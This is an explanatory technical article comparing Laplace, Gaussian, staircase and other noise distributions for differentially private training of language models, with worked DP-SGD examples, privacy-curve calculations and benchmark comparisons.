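# Gaussian, Laplace and other noise in differentially private training of language models on personal text

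## Training on personal text with clipped and noisy gradients

Differentially private training produces a model that depends only slightly on any one person's data. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The private version limits how much a single piece of text can change the parameters, then adds random noise to the combined change. Most current systems draw this noise from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, is the older choice in this field and is still standard for publishing single statistics. The choice of distribution affects how much noise a given privacy guarantee requires.

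Language models need this protection because they can memorise text and repeat it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a simple attack on GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an email header whose From, To and Subject lines were empty. Across three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 distinct addresses that occur in the Enron emails, a company archive in the model's training data. The researchers had to check against that archive because models also readily produce realistic addresses that belong to nobody.

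In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) verified by hand 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models. They then gave the models up to 80 tokens (words or word pieces) of the text before each item. The model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses. The smallest model they tried, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7%. The researchers chose these older models because their training data is open to inspection, and the rates in a current commercial model could be quite different.

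Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering personal information out of the data before training. Filtering works best for items with a recognisable format, which a sentence about somebody's divorce lacks. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every piece of text, whatever it contains.

### What the guarantee compares

The guarantee rests on a comparison between two datasets that are almost the same. Two datasets are neighbouring if one of them contains exactly one privacy unit more than the other. The privacy unit is whatever the guarantee protects as a whole, which might be one text sequence, one document or everything one person wrote. (Some authors swap one unit for another instead of adding or removing one. A swap is a removal followed by an addition, so a pure guarantee of ε for the first kind of neighbour becomes 2ε for the second.)

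A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M can be an entire training run, and S can be, for example, the set of all models that complete "Anna's phone number is" correctly. If δ = 0 and training without Anna's text produces such a model with probability 1%, then training with her text produces one with probability at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and at most about 55% at ε = 4.

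*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper) builds its theory on pure differential privacy, the case δ = 0. A positive δ loosens the guarantee, so it needs to be small. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and withholds it otherwise, satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet gives no privacy to the people whose records it publishes. Dwork and colleagues discuss a procedure of this kind and reject the "lottery" philosophy behind it. The usual precaution is to set δ below one divided by the number of records, so that even this procedure would expose fewer than one record on average.

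By design, the definition does not protect general facts. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a study links smoking to lung disease, and a reader who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at risk. The reader would have drawn the same conclusion even if Alice had not taken part in the study. A language model may likewise learn how people write about an illness from a thousand patients' messages.

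Two properties make the definition useful for training. First, anything computed from a private output without going back to the data is just as private, so a guarantee on the parameters extends to every sentence the model later generates. Second, the guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows for an attacker who has the model's parameters, fully understands the training procedure and perhaps controls all the other training data.

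### Sensitivity and the two densities

The amount of noise a release needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that one privacy unit can change the released quantity. If the release is a list of numbers, its sensitivity depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, a change of (3, 4) has ℓ1 norm 7 and ℓ2 norm 5. Δ₁ and Δ₂ denote the sensitivity in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

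Laplace noise with scale b has the density

p(z) = (1/2b) · exp(−|z|/b)

and a standard deviation of √2·b. Dwork and colleagues proved that adding independent Laplace noise with b = Δ₁/ε to every coordinate gives pure ε-differential privacy. Suppose a clinic publishes how many of its patients mention insomnia. One patient changes that count by at most 1, so b = 1/ε is enough whether the clinic has fifty patients or fifty thousand.

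Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has the density

p(z) = (1/(σ√(2π))) · exp(−z²/(2σ²)).

In *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes on private learning, Brown and Liu (2026) prove that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε, where Δ₂ is the L2 sensitivity, suffices for (ε, δ)-differential privacy when ε is at most 1. This σ grows without bound as δ goes to zero. A sharper proof could not avoid that, because Gaussian noise with any finite σ fails to satisfy pure differential privacy, where δ = 0.

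Laplace and Gaussian noise involve different norms because their densities have different exponents. When noise is independent across coordinates, its joint density is the product of the coordinate densities, so the exponents add. The sum is −‖z‖₁/b for Laplace noise and −‖z‖₂²/(2σ²) for Gaussian noise. The density at a noise vector z therefore depends only on its ℓ1 norm for Laplace noise and only on its ℓ2 norm for Gaussian noise.

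### One step of DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues' method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), adds noise during training rather than to the finished parameters. They explain that nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move a neural network's final parameters, and that adding enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

Each step begins with a random batch. Every example in the dataset enters it independently with probability q, the sampling rate, so the batch size varies a little from step to step. (Many implementations instead shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, which is easier to program but does not quite match the privacy analysis.) Suppose the model has only two parameters, currently (2, −1), and the batch contains three examples.

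The computer then calculates a separate gradient for each of the three examples. This per-example gradient is the change to the parameters indicated by that example alone, with the sign reversed because training subtracts gradients. Ordinary training needs only the batch's total. Keeping the individual gradients separate takes more memory and time, but clipping requires them.

Clipping compares the ℓ2 norm of each gradient with a threshold C. A gradient within the threshold stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction. With C = 1:

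| Example | Per-example gradient | ℓ2 norm | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| second | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| third | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 0.4). Removing the first example changes the sum to (0.3, −0.4). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which has an ℓ2 norm of 1. No example can change the sum by more than C in that norm. The purpose of clipping is to guarantee this bound, because raw gradients can be arbitrarily large and their sum has no finite sensitivity. In the ℓ1 norm, the same change has size 1.4, so Laplace noise would need either a larger scale or a different clipping rule.

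DP-SGD then draws an independent Gaussian number for each parameter and adds it to the sum of the clipped gradients. The standard deviation σ of this noise is C times the noise multiplier. (Abadi and colleagues use σ for the multiplier itself.) With a multiplier of 1, the two draws might be −0.5 and 0.7, which turns the sum into (0.4, 1.1). DP-SGD divides this by the expected batch size, say 3, to get (0.13, 0.37), multiplies by a learning rate of 0.1 and subtracts the result from the parameters, which move from (2, −1) to about (1.987, −1.037).

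In this small example, the noise turned a clipped sum that pointed mostly along the first parameter into one that points mostly along the second. Clipping had already changed the direction, because the raw gradients sum to (3.3, 3.6). A higher threshold C would distort the gradients less but add more noise, because σ is proportional to C. In practice, large batches make the method work. A thousand examples that broadly agree add up to a long vector, while the noise has the same standard deviation as it did for three. Larger models have more total noise because every parameter gets its own draw. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2024) note in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that this total grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

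Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) applies the same method at a realistic scale, training a model with four billion parameters to summarise chat conversations. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The run uses 14,732 training examples, an effective batch size of 1,024 and C = 0.001. The user sets ε = 4 and δ = 0.00002, and the software calculates the noise multiplier needed to meet them over three passes through the data, or about 43 updates. Training raises the model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, from 0.341 to 0.487. The same training without privacy raises it to 0.512, so the private run achieves about 85% of the non-private gain. The privacy unit is a single conversation with its summary, so a person who appears in twenty conversations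 has weaker protection than ε = 4 suggests.

### From Laplace-like to Gaussian noise

Some early methods for gradient descent with noisy updates used noise other than Gaussian. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, credit Williams and McSherry with the first study of such methods. In 2013 Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate published a stochastic version, in *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates*. They assumed gradients of ℓ2 norm at most 1, used each example in only one batch, and added a noise vector whose density is proportional to exp(−(ε/2)·‖z‖₂). This gives pure differential privacy. The noise is Laplace when there is a single parameter, but with several it differs from independent Laplace draws because the exponent contains the ℓ2 norm instead of the ℓ1 norm. Bassily and colleagues then moved to (ε, δ)-differential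 privacy and used the randomness of the sampling to run many more steps with little loss of privacy. In 2016 Abadi and colleagues applied the approach to neural networks. They clipped gradients instead of assuming a bound on their size, added Gaussian noise, and tracked the total privacy loss much more tightly. They tested the method only on images, reaching 97% accuracy on handwritten digits and 73% on small colour photographs at ε = 8, and left language modelling to later work.

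Yu and colleagues later fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With differential privacy at ε = 6.7, the model was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% without privacy. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest openly available language model trained this way up to then.

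The Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms are simplest to justify when a curator adds noise to one answer and releases it once. DP-SGD instead releases a noisy number for every trained parameter at every step. That is millions of numbers per step, or about a billion for VaultGemma, and a worked example by Abadi and colleagues has 10,000 steps. Does the noise that suits a single answer still suit this many numbers, released this many times?

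## The privacy loss of one noisy number

Most of the disagreement over Laplace and Gaussian noise already arises with a single number. Suppose the clinic's insomnia count is 101 with Anna's record and 100 without it. An attacker knows everything about the data except whether it includes her record, and has to decide that from the noisy count.

### A loss for every output

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how many times as likely that output is with Anna's record as without it. The attacker learns nothing from an output with a loss of 0, while an output with a loss of 0.69 is twice as likely if Anna is in the data. Because the noise is random, the loss is random too, and its distribution depends on the noise.

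Let x be the published count minus 100, so that the noise is centred on 1 with Anna and on 0 without her. For Laplace noise, dividing one density by the other and taking the logarithm gives

L(x) = (|x| − |x − 1|) / b.

The distances from x to 100 and to 101 differ by at most 1, so the loss always lies between −1/b and 1/b. Setting b = 1/ε caps the loss at ε, which is all pure differential privacy requires. The loss often reaches this cap. It is exactly 1/b for every output of 101 or more, and half of all outputs fall in that range if Anna is in the data.

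For Gaussian noise the exponents contain squares, and the x² terms cancel:

L(x) = (x² − (x − 1)²) / (2σ²) = (2x − 1) / (2σ²).

This loss is linear in x. With Anna in the data, x is 1 plus a normal draw of standard deviation σ, so the loss is also normal, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². The loss has no upper limit, so for any ε some outputs have a loss larger than ε, and δ must be positive to account for them.

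### Calibrating both noises at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵

It is tempting to read δ as the probability that the loss exceeds ε, but that is slightly too strict. In the definition, the worst set S consists of exactly the outputs whose loss is above ε. The smallest δ that works is therefore

δ(ε) = Pr[loss above ε, with Anna] − e^ε · Pr[loss above ε, without Anna],

where both terms refer to the same set of outputs. Plotted against ε, this is the mechanism's privacy curve. For Laplace noise it is 1 − exp((ε − 1/b)/2) up to ε = 1/b, and zero from there on. For Gaussian noise it is

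δ(ε) = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw is at most t. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if this expression is at most δ. No formula gives σ directly, but a computer finds it by bisection in an instant.

At ε = 1, Laplace noise needs b = 1, which means a standard deviation of 1.41, and does not use the allowance δ. The classical Gaussian formula, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, gives a standard deviation of 4.84 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Brown and Liu's version, with 2 in place of 1.25, gives 4.94. The exact condition gives 3.73, about 41% less variance than the classical formula.

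The classical formula adds more noise than necessary for two reasons. Its proof requires the loss to exceed ε with probability at most δ, which is stricter than the definition and raises the required σ from 3.73 to 4.38. The proof then replaces the normal tail with a simpler bound, which raises σ to 4.84. At σ = 3.73 the loss exceeds 1 with probability 0.00016, sixteen times δ. This still satisfies the definition because nearly all of those losses are only just above 1.

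The formula is also proven only for ε below 1. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it gives σ = 0.484, but the true requirement is 0.50, and using the smaller value results in a δ of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the target. Balle and Wang show that this failure is unavoidable because, for large ε and any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least 1/√(2ε). It therefore cannot keep shrinking in proportion to 1/ε, as the Laplace scale can.

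The Gaussian therefore needs 2.6 times the standard deviation of Laplace noise in this comparison, or seven times the variance. A smaller δ widens the gap. At δ = 10⁻⁹ the Gaussian needs σ = 5.5, while the Laplace scale stays the same. *Count on Your Elders* (2024) notes more generally that, for any fixed sensitivities, Gaussian noise is larger than Laplace noise once δ is small enough.

### The staircase mechanism

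Laplace noise is not quite the best choice for a single pure release either. Geng and Viswanath (2012) found the optimal noise in *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*. Its density looks like a staircase descending on both sides of a central plateau. For sensitivity 1, the plateau runs from −γ to γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Each step beyond it is one unit wide and e^−ε times as high as the step before. Shifting the density sideways by one unit changes its height at any point by at most one step, so the loss is always −ε, 0 or ε.

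"Optimal" has a precise meaning here. Choose any cost that depends only on the size of the error, grows with it, and does not grow too fast. The absolute error and the squared error both qualify. Among all noise distributions that give pure ε-differential privacy, a staircase then has the lowest expected cost. The choice of cost determines γ, so there is no single staircase that suits everybody. The theorem also assumes that the answer can be any real number and that the designer knows nothing about the query except its sensitivity. (Geng and Viswanath also considered noise whose distribution changes with the true answer. They showed that it does no better, under a technical condition that they expect to be unnecessary.)

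At ε = 1, staircase noise has the lowest possible variance, 1.918, which is 4% less than the Laplace variance of 2. As ε shrinks, both variances grow without limit but differ by only about 1/12, so Laplace noise is nearly optimal when privacy is strong. It is far from optimal when privacy is weak. At ε = 10, the staircase variance is about one twenty-third of the Laplace variance, though both are small.

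*Mind the Gap* (Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2026) notes that researchers have characterised the optimal noise for one number only when ε = 0 or δ = 0. It also points out that a simple alternative, a Laplace distribution with its tails cut off, needs less noise than the exactly calibrated Gaussian at every pair (ε, δ). At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the cut falls at ±11.4 and the standard deviation is still 1.41. The drawback is that an output beyond the cut for one dataset can only have come from the other. If Anna is in the data, there is a 10⁻⁵ probability that the published count proves it.

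### One pair against the whole curve

All of these results minimise noise at one chosen pair, and a mechanism that needs little noise there, such as the staircase, can give weak privacy elsewhere on its curve. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) shows that a staircase with γ equal to one half and a pure guarantee of ε₀ has a δ of (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) at ε = 0. For ε₀ = 1 this is 0.46, the highest value that any mechanism with this guarantee can have, compared with 0.39 for Laplace noise with b = 1.

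The comparison between 1.41 and 3.73 has the same problem. The table gives δ at several values of ε for the noises calibrated above, and for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the Laplace noise.

| ε | Laplace, b = 1 (st. dev. 1.41) | Gaussian, σ = 1.41 | Gaussian, σ = 3.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.124 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.001 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

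The Laplace noise and the wider Gaussian both satisfy (1, 10⁻⁵), but the Gaussian has the smaller δ at every ε below about 0.9999. Its average loss is 0.036, about a tenth of the Laplace average of 0.37. The extra noise therefore adds a good deal of privacy that a comparison at (1, 10⁻⁵) doesn't show. The advantage of Laplace noise is that its loss never exceeds 1, while the Gaussian loss does so about once in 6,000 releases.

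When the two kinds of noise have equal standard deviations, their curves cross at ε ≈ 0.89. Gaussian noise gives more privacy below that point, and Laplace noise gives more above it. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek et al., 2024) proposes a way to measure such trade-offs. It considers an attacker who starts with some prior belief that Anna is in the data, sees the output and guesses as well as possible whether she is. The regret of choosing one mechanism over another is the most that this choice can lower the attacker's error rate under any prior.

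The paper's standard example compares Laplace noise with b = 1 and Gaussian noise with σ = 1. The regret is 0.005 for choosing Laplace and 0.034 for choosing the Gaussian, which favors Laplace, but the Laplace noise has twice the variance because b = 1 means a standard deviation of 1.41. Raising σ to 1.41 matches the variances and reverses the result, with a regret of 0.059 for Laplace and 0.011 for the Gaussian.

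Two mechanisms with the same ε and δ can differ in how well they protect privacy, even when they use the same type of noise. Kaissis and colleagues compared settings of DP-SGD that all satisfy (4, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy but use different sampling rates and noise multipliers. The bound on an attacker's chance of reconstructing a training example rose by 15% from one extreme to the other, and earlier experiments had shown that real attacks come very close to this bound.

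*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting a single number, μ, instead. A mechanism has the guarantee μ if telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a normal draw with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. For one Gaussian release of sensitivity 1, μ is exactly 1/σ, and it determines the whole curve. The paper compares the full curve with the (ε, δ) pair for a published image-training run with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker wrongly concludes that 10% of the people outside the data are in it, the pair alone would allow that attacker to correctly identify up to 99.95% of the people who are in it, while the full curve allows at most 61%.

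The single number μ also makes guarantees with different δ comparable. Gomez and colleagues point out that a Gaussian mechanism at (ε, δ) = (8, 10⁻⁹) is more private than one at (6, 10⁻⁵), despite its larger ε. Kulynych and Honkela (2026) calculate in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* that μ = 1 corresponds to ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸.

However, μ compares every mechanism with a Gaussian curve, so it is not a neutral measure for choosing between noise families. Laplace noise with b = 1 has μ = 1.03, which Gaussian noise achieves with σ = 0.97. By this measure, the Gaussian needs less noise than the Laplace distribution, and *Differentially Private Multivariate Statistics with an Application to Contingency Table Analysis* (2022) reports the same ordering for vectors at all but very weak privacy levels. But μ does not reflect that the Laplace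 loss never exceeds 1. Kulynych and Honkela start instead from a pure guarantee of ε and ask which μ deserves the same trust. Their cautious rule is μ = ε/5, or ε/3 where low-probability events do not matter. For ε = 1, these rules give σ = 5 and σ = 3.

The Gaussian equivalent of the same Laplace noise therefore has a standard deviation between 0.97 and 5, depending on which part of the curve is used for the comparison. A claim that one noise is better than the other at equal privacy needs to specify how privacy is measured.

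### The test at ε = 0

Some advocates of Laplace noise base their case on the far left of the curve, where ε is small. *Lap2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "left privacy wall", where δ approaches 1 as ε approaches 0 and adding noise brings little further privacy. It argues that both noises have this problem but that δ rises faster for the Gaussian. An earlier paper from the same group, *PLRV-O* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), argues that Gaussian noise has an inherent difficulty at strong privacy because σ must grow like 1/ε.

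The value of δ at ε = 0 does have a useful meaning. It equals the attacker's best possible advantage, which is the share of people in the data whom the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of people outside it whom the attacker wrongly accuses. A value of 1 would mean that the attacker is always right. For one number of sensitivity 1,

δ(0) = 1 − exp(−1/(2b)) for Laplace noise, and δ(0) = 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1 for Gaussian noise.

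For a single number, the advantage δ(0) is not close to 1 at ordinary noise levels with either distribution, and it falls towards 0 as the noise grows. At the shared standard deviation of 1.41, the advantage is 0.393 for Laplace noise and 0.276 for Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has the lower advantage, and so protects better by this measure, at every standard deviation above about 0.3. Below that, both values exceed 0.9 and neither noise gives much protection. When the noise is wide, Laplace noise needs about 1.77 times the Gaussian's standard deviation to reach the same δ(0).

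The argument about 1/ε also fails at this end of the curve, because that growth comes from the classical formula. Balle and Wang introduced their exact calibration partly to show that the growth is unnecessary, and they prove that σ = 1/(2δ) is enough even at ε = 0. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact requirement there is a σ of about 39,900, while Laplace noise would need a standard deviation of about 70,700.

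Analyzing one release cannot settle where a δ near 1 comes from, because Mohammady and colleagues study training runs with many steps and random batches. One possible source is a formula they give for converting their totals into a guarantee. It is one of two, and it yields an upper bound on δ that tends to 1 as ε falls to 0, whatever the noise. If a plot uses that bound, the rise in δ toward 1 comes from the bound and is not evidence about the Gaussian distribution.

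Even a correct value of δ(0) is only one point on the curve, and optimising for it alone leads to a poor choice of noise. *Optimal Noise-Adding Mechanism in Additive Differential Privacy* (2018) shows that the least noise achieving a given δ at ε = 0 is uniform with width 1/δ. Its variance is about half that of the exactly calibrated Gaussian; the paper's threefold gain is relative to the looser σ = 1/(2δ). Uniform noise protects Anna poorly because, although most outputs reveal nothing about her, with probability δ the output falls where only one of the two datasets could have produced it, and the loss is infinite.

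## How the number of released coordinates favours one noise or the other

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of a single number are the same, so the choice of norm matters only when a clinic publishes more than one count. Suppose the clinic asks every patient k yes-or-no questions and publishes the number of yes answers to each. One patient can change every total by 1, so the ℓ1 sensitivity is k and the ℓ2 sensitivity is √k. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Laplace noise then needs a standard deviation of 1.41·k on each total, and Gaussian noise needs 3.73·√k. Laplace noise is smaller for up to six questions, and Gaussian noise for seven or more. With 100 questions, the standard deviation is 141 for Laplace noise and 37 for Gaussian noise.

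The effect of releasing more totals depends on how many of them one person can change. If the clinic sorts its patients into 100 age groups and publishes the size of each group, one patient changes only one total, by 1. The L1 and L2 sensitivities are then both 1, and Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 is enough for any number of groups.

In both examples, the query determines the two sensitivities. For a gradient, clipping sets the sensitivity, so the designer can choose which norm to clip. ℓ1 clipping works like the ℓ2 clipping described earlier, except that it shrinks a gradient until the absolute values of its entries sum to at most C.

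### Which norm each noise needs

Let g be the clipped gradient of Anna's text, and let o be the noisy sum, measured from what the sum would be without her text. With independent Laplace noise on every coordinate, the privacy loss is

L(o) = (‖o‖₁ − ‖o − g‖₁) / b.

The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses at each coordinate, and the loss at coordinate i is at most |gᵢ|/b. The total is therefore at most ‖g‖₁/b, and Mohammady and colleagues prove that clipping the ℓ1 norm at C caps it at C/b. No smaller cap is possible, because the loss equals ‖g‖₁/b whenever the noise on every coordinate has the same sign as Anna's gradient there. Each sign matches with probability 1/2, so for a gradient with 125 million non-zero entries, they all match with probability 2^−125,000,000, which will never happen in practice. A pure guarantee must still cover this output, because δ = 0 allows no exceptions.

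With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean ‖g‖₂²/(2σ²) and variance ‖g‖₂²/σ², so it depends on the ℓ2 norm of g but not on its direction or number of entries. A vector with ℓ2 sensitivity C therefore has exactly the same privacy curve as a single number with sensitivity C. For example, σ = 3.73·C gives (1, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy for one number, and also for a vector of 125 million numbers with ℓ2 sensitivity C.

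### The gap at 125 million parameters

The ℓ1 norm of a vector with d entries is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm. RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-Large, has 125 million parameters, so √d is about 11,180 for its gradient. The ratio of the two norms reaches this maximum only if all the entries have the same absolute value. If the entries look like draws from a normal distribution, the ratio is √(2/π)·√d, or about 8,900. If only one entry is non-zero, the ratio is 1. ℓ1 clipping would therefore do little harm to a gradient concentrated on a few parameters, and most harm to one in which very many coordinates each contribute a little.

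Suppose a batch contains 1,000 examples whose spread-out gradients all point in the same direction, and a single step must satisfy ε = 1. With ℓ2 clipping at 1, the clipped gradients sum to a vector of length 1,000. At δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise adds a standard deviation of 3.73 in the direction of that vector, so the signal is 268 times the noise. With ℓ1 clipping at 1, each gradient has an ℓ2 length of only 1/8,900, so their sum has length 0.11. Laplace noise adds a standard deviation of 1.41 in that direction, so the signal is about 8% of the noise.

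Adjusting the clipping threshold C does not help. While C is small enough to clip every gradient, doubling it doubles both the signal and the noise. Once C is large enough that no gradient is clipped, raising it further only adds noise.

Mohammady and colleagues also describe the gap as a difference in volume. The vectors with ℓ1 norm at most C fill a much smaller region than those with ℓ2 norm at most C. With 20 coordinates, the ratio is already about 1 to 60 billion. The difference in width is much smaller, because volume multiplies it once for every dimension. Raising the ℓ1 threshold by a factor of 3.5 makes the two volumes equal at 20 coordinates. At 125 million coordinates the factor is about 8,500, close to the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm for a vector with normally distributed entries.

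The same paper tests Laplace noise with ℓ1 clipping as a baseline. The researchers trained all of RoBERTa-base on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). They also trained a small image network with about 26,000 parameters to recognise the ten handwritten digits in MNIST. The table gives test accuracy at the weakest and strongest privacy levels they report.

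| Task | ε | Laplace, ℓ1 clipping | Gaussian, ℓ2 clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3.74 | 50.3% | 90.3% |
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| QNLI | 3.65 | 50.8% | 83.3% |
| QNLI | 0.52 | 50.0% | 80.4% |
| MNIST | 3.42 | 51.8% | 97.3% |
| MNIST | 0.13 | 10.4% | 87.4% |

On both language tasks, the model trained with Laplace noise does no better than guessing, even at the largest ε. The image network learns something at ε = 3.42. This fits the explanation, because √d is only about 160 for its 26,000 parameters. At ε = 0.13 it also does no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten digits.

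### The shape of the noise and the demand for δ = 0

These baselines make Laplace noise look unusable for large models, but they change both the noise distribution and the clipping rule. They use ℓ1 clipping, which a pure guarantee requires, even though the image runs allow δ = 10⁻⁵ and so don't need it. The paper's own method, Lap2, keeps the Laplace noise and drops the ℓ1 clipping. The next question is how much noise a pure guarantee would need if the designer could choose any noise distribution.

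Bassily and colleagues proved lower bounds on the excess loss for convex problems, in which every local minimum is a global one. The excess is how far the total training loss over n records ends up above its minimum. They assume that one record can change the slope of the total loss by at most 1, and that the d parameters lie in a region of diameter 1. For every pure ε-differentially private method, some dataset forces an excess of order d/ε. If the method may use a δ well below 1/n, the bound is of order √d/ε. Both bounds are capped at n, because no choice of parameters can have a larger excess.

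Ignoring constant factors, the pure bound implies that at ε = 1 and d = 125 million, a private model learns almost nothing on some datasets until n is around 125 million. With a positive δ, the threshold is around 11,180. SST-2, with about 67,000 training examples, falls between the two thresholds.

The proof of the pure bound builds on work by Hardt and Talwar and uses a counting argument. It starts with vectors of length 1 whose d entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. From these, one can choose a collection, exponentially large in d, in which any two vectors differ in at least a quarter of their signs and are therefore at least 1 apart. For each vector v in the collection, a dataset of k copies of v has the sum k·v, so the sums of any two of these datasets are at least k apart.

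Suppose a pure mechanism publishes the sum with an error of less than k/2 at least half the time. Turning one dataset in the collection into another takes k removals and k additions, which change the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^(2kε). So whichever dataset the mechanism is run on, its output must fall within k/2 of each of the other sums with probability at least ½·e^(−2kε). These regions do not overlap, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. Since the collection has 2^(cd) members for some constant c, this is possible only if k is at least of order d/ε. For any smaller k, the mechanism must sometimes be wrong by k/2 or more.

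This argument fails when δ is positive. It relies on probabilities that are exponentially small in d, far below any practical δ, so the definition no longer requires the mechanism's output to have any chance of landing near the other sums.

The argument assumes no particular noise distribution, so the bound applies to all of them. Independent Laplace noise comes within a constant factor of it. With ℓ2 clipping at 1, the ℓ1 sensitivity can be as large as √d, which requires a Laplace scale of b = √d/ε. The noise vector then has a length of about √2·d/ε, the same order as the lower bound.

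### Noise shaped to the ℓ2 norm

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate's early method, described above, offers an improvement by using noise with a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/b). By the triangle inequality, adding a gradient g changes ‖z‖₂ by at most ‖g‖₂, so the privacy loss never exceeds ‖g‖₂/b. This noise therefore gives a pure guarantee with ordinary ℓ2 clipping and b = C/ε, and the factor √d seems to disappear.

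Suppose the noise is a vector whose density falls off as exp(−r/b) with the distance r from the centre. A computer can draw it by picking a random direction and then a length from a Gamma distribution with mean d·b. The mean grows with d because the surface of a sphere of radius r grows as r^(d−1), which puts almost all of the probability far from the centre. For C = 1, ε = 1 and 125 million parameters, the noise has a mean length of 125 million, with a standard deviation of about 11,000. That is 29% shorter than independent Laplace noise with the same pure differential privacy guarantee, but the length still grows in proportion to d.

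The same distribution gives privacy with much less noise when δ is positive. The privacy loss reaches its cap of 1/b only if the noise points in exactly the same direction as Anna's gradient. In d = 125 million dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the typical loss is about 1/√d of the cap. If δ covers the rare larger losses, b can be smaller by a factor of that order. *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ2 Mechanism* (2025) finds that this distribution has lower error than both Laplace and Gaussian noise over a range of privacy parameters. Its error equals that of Laplace noise for a single number and approaches that of Gaussian noise as the number of coordinates grows.

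The table compares the two causes using the approximate length of the noise vector for 125 million parameters with ℓ2 clipping at 1.

| Noise | ε = 1, δ = 0 | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| independent Laplace | 177 million | a constant factor above the Gaussian |
| density exp(−‖z‖₂/b) | 125 million | about 41,700 |
| Gaussian | impossible | 41,700 |

The entry for Laplace noise at δ = 10⁻⁵ comes from *Count on Your Elders*, which bounds the extra variance by a constant factor, close to 2 when ε is small. Changing the shape of the noise within a column therefore changes its length by a modest factor, while requiring δ = 0 multiplies the length by thousands. The ℓ1-clipped baselines failed mainly because they used the clipping rule for a pure guarantee.

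Bassily and colleagues reach the pure lower bound, up to constants, with a different kind of algorithm that draws the final parameters at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the training loss rises. Even their efficient version takes a number of operations that grows at least as fast as d⁴, which is about 2 × 10³² for RoBERTa-base. The method also assumes a convex loss, which a neural network does not have. In convex problems where the minimum is sharp enough that one record can barely move it, they first use noise of the form exp(−‖z‖₂/b) to narrow down the region, then sample within it. They explain that noisy gradient descent does not appear to reach the pure bound, because running it for enough steps depends on a composition rule that needs a positive δ.

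### Releasing one number per step

If pure privacy requires so much noise because of the number of coordinates, then Laplace noise should become usable in a method that releases only one number per step. Zeroth-order optimisation provides such methods. It trains a model by comparing values of the loss and never computes a gradient. People usually choose it because it needs little more memory than running the model.

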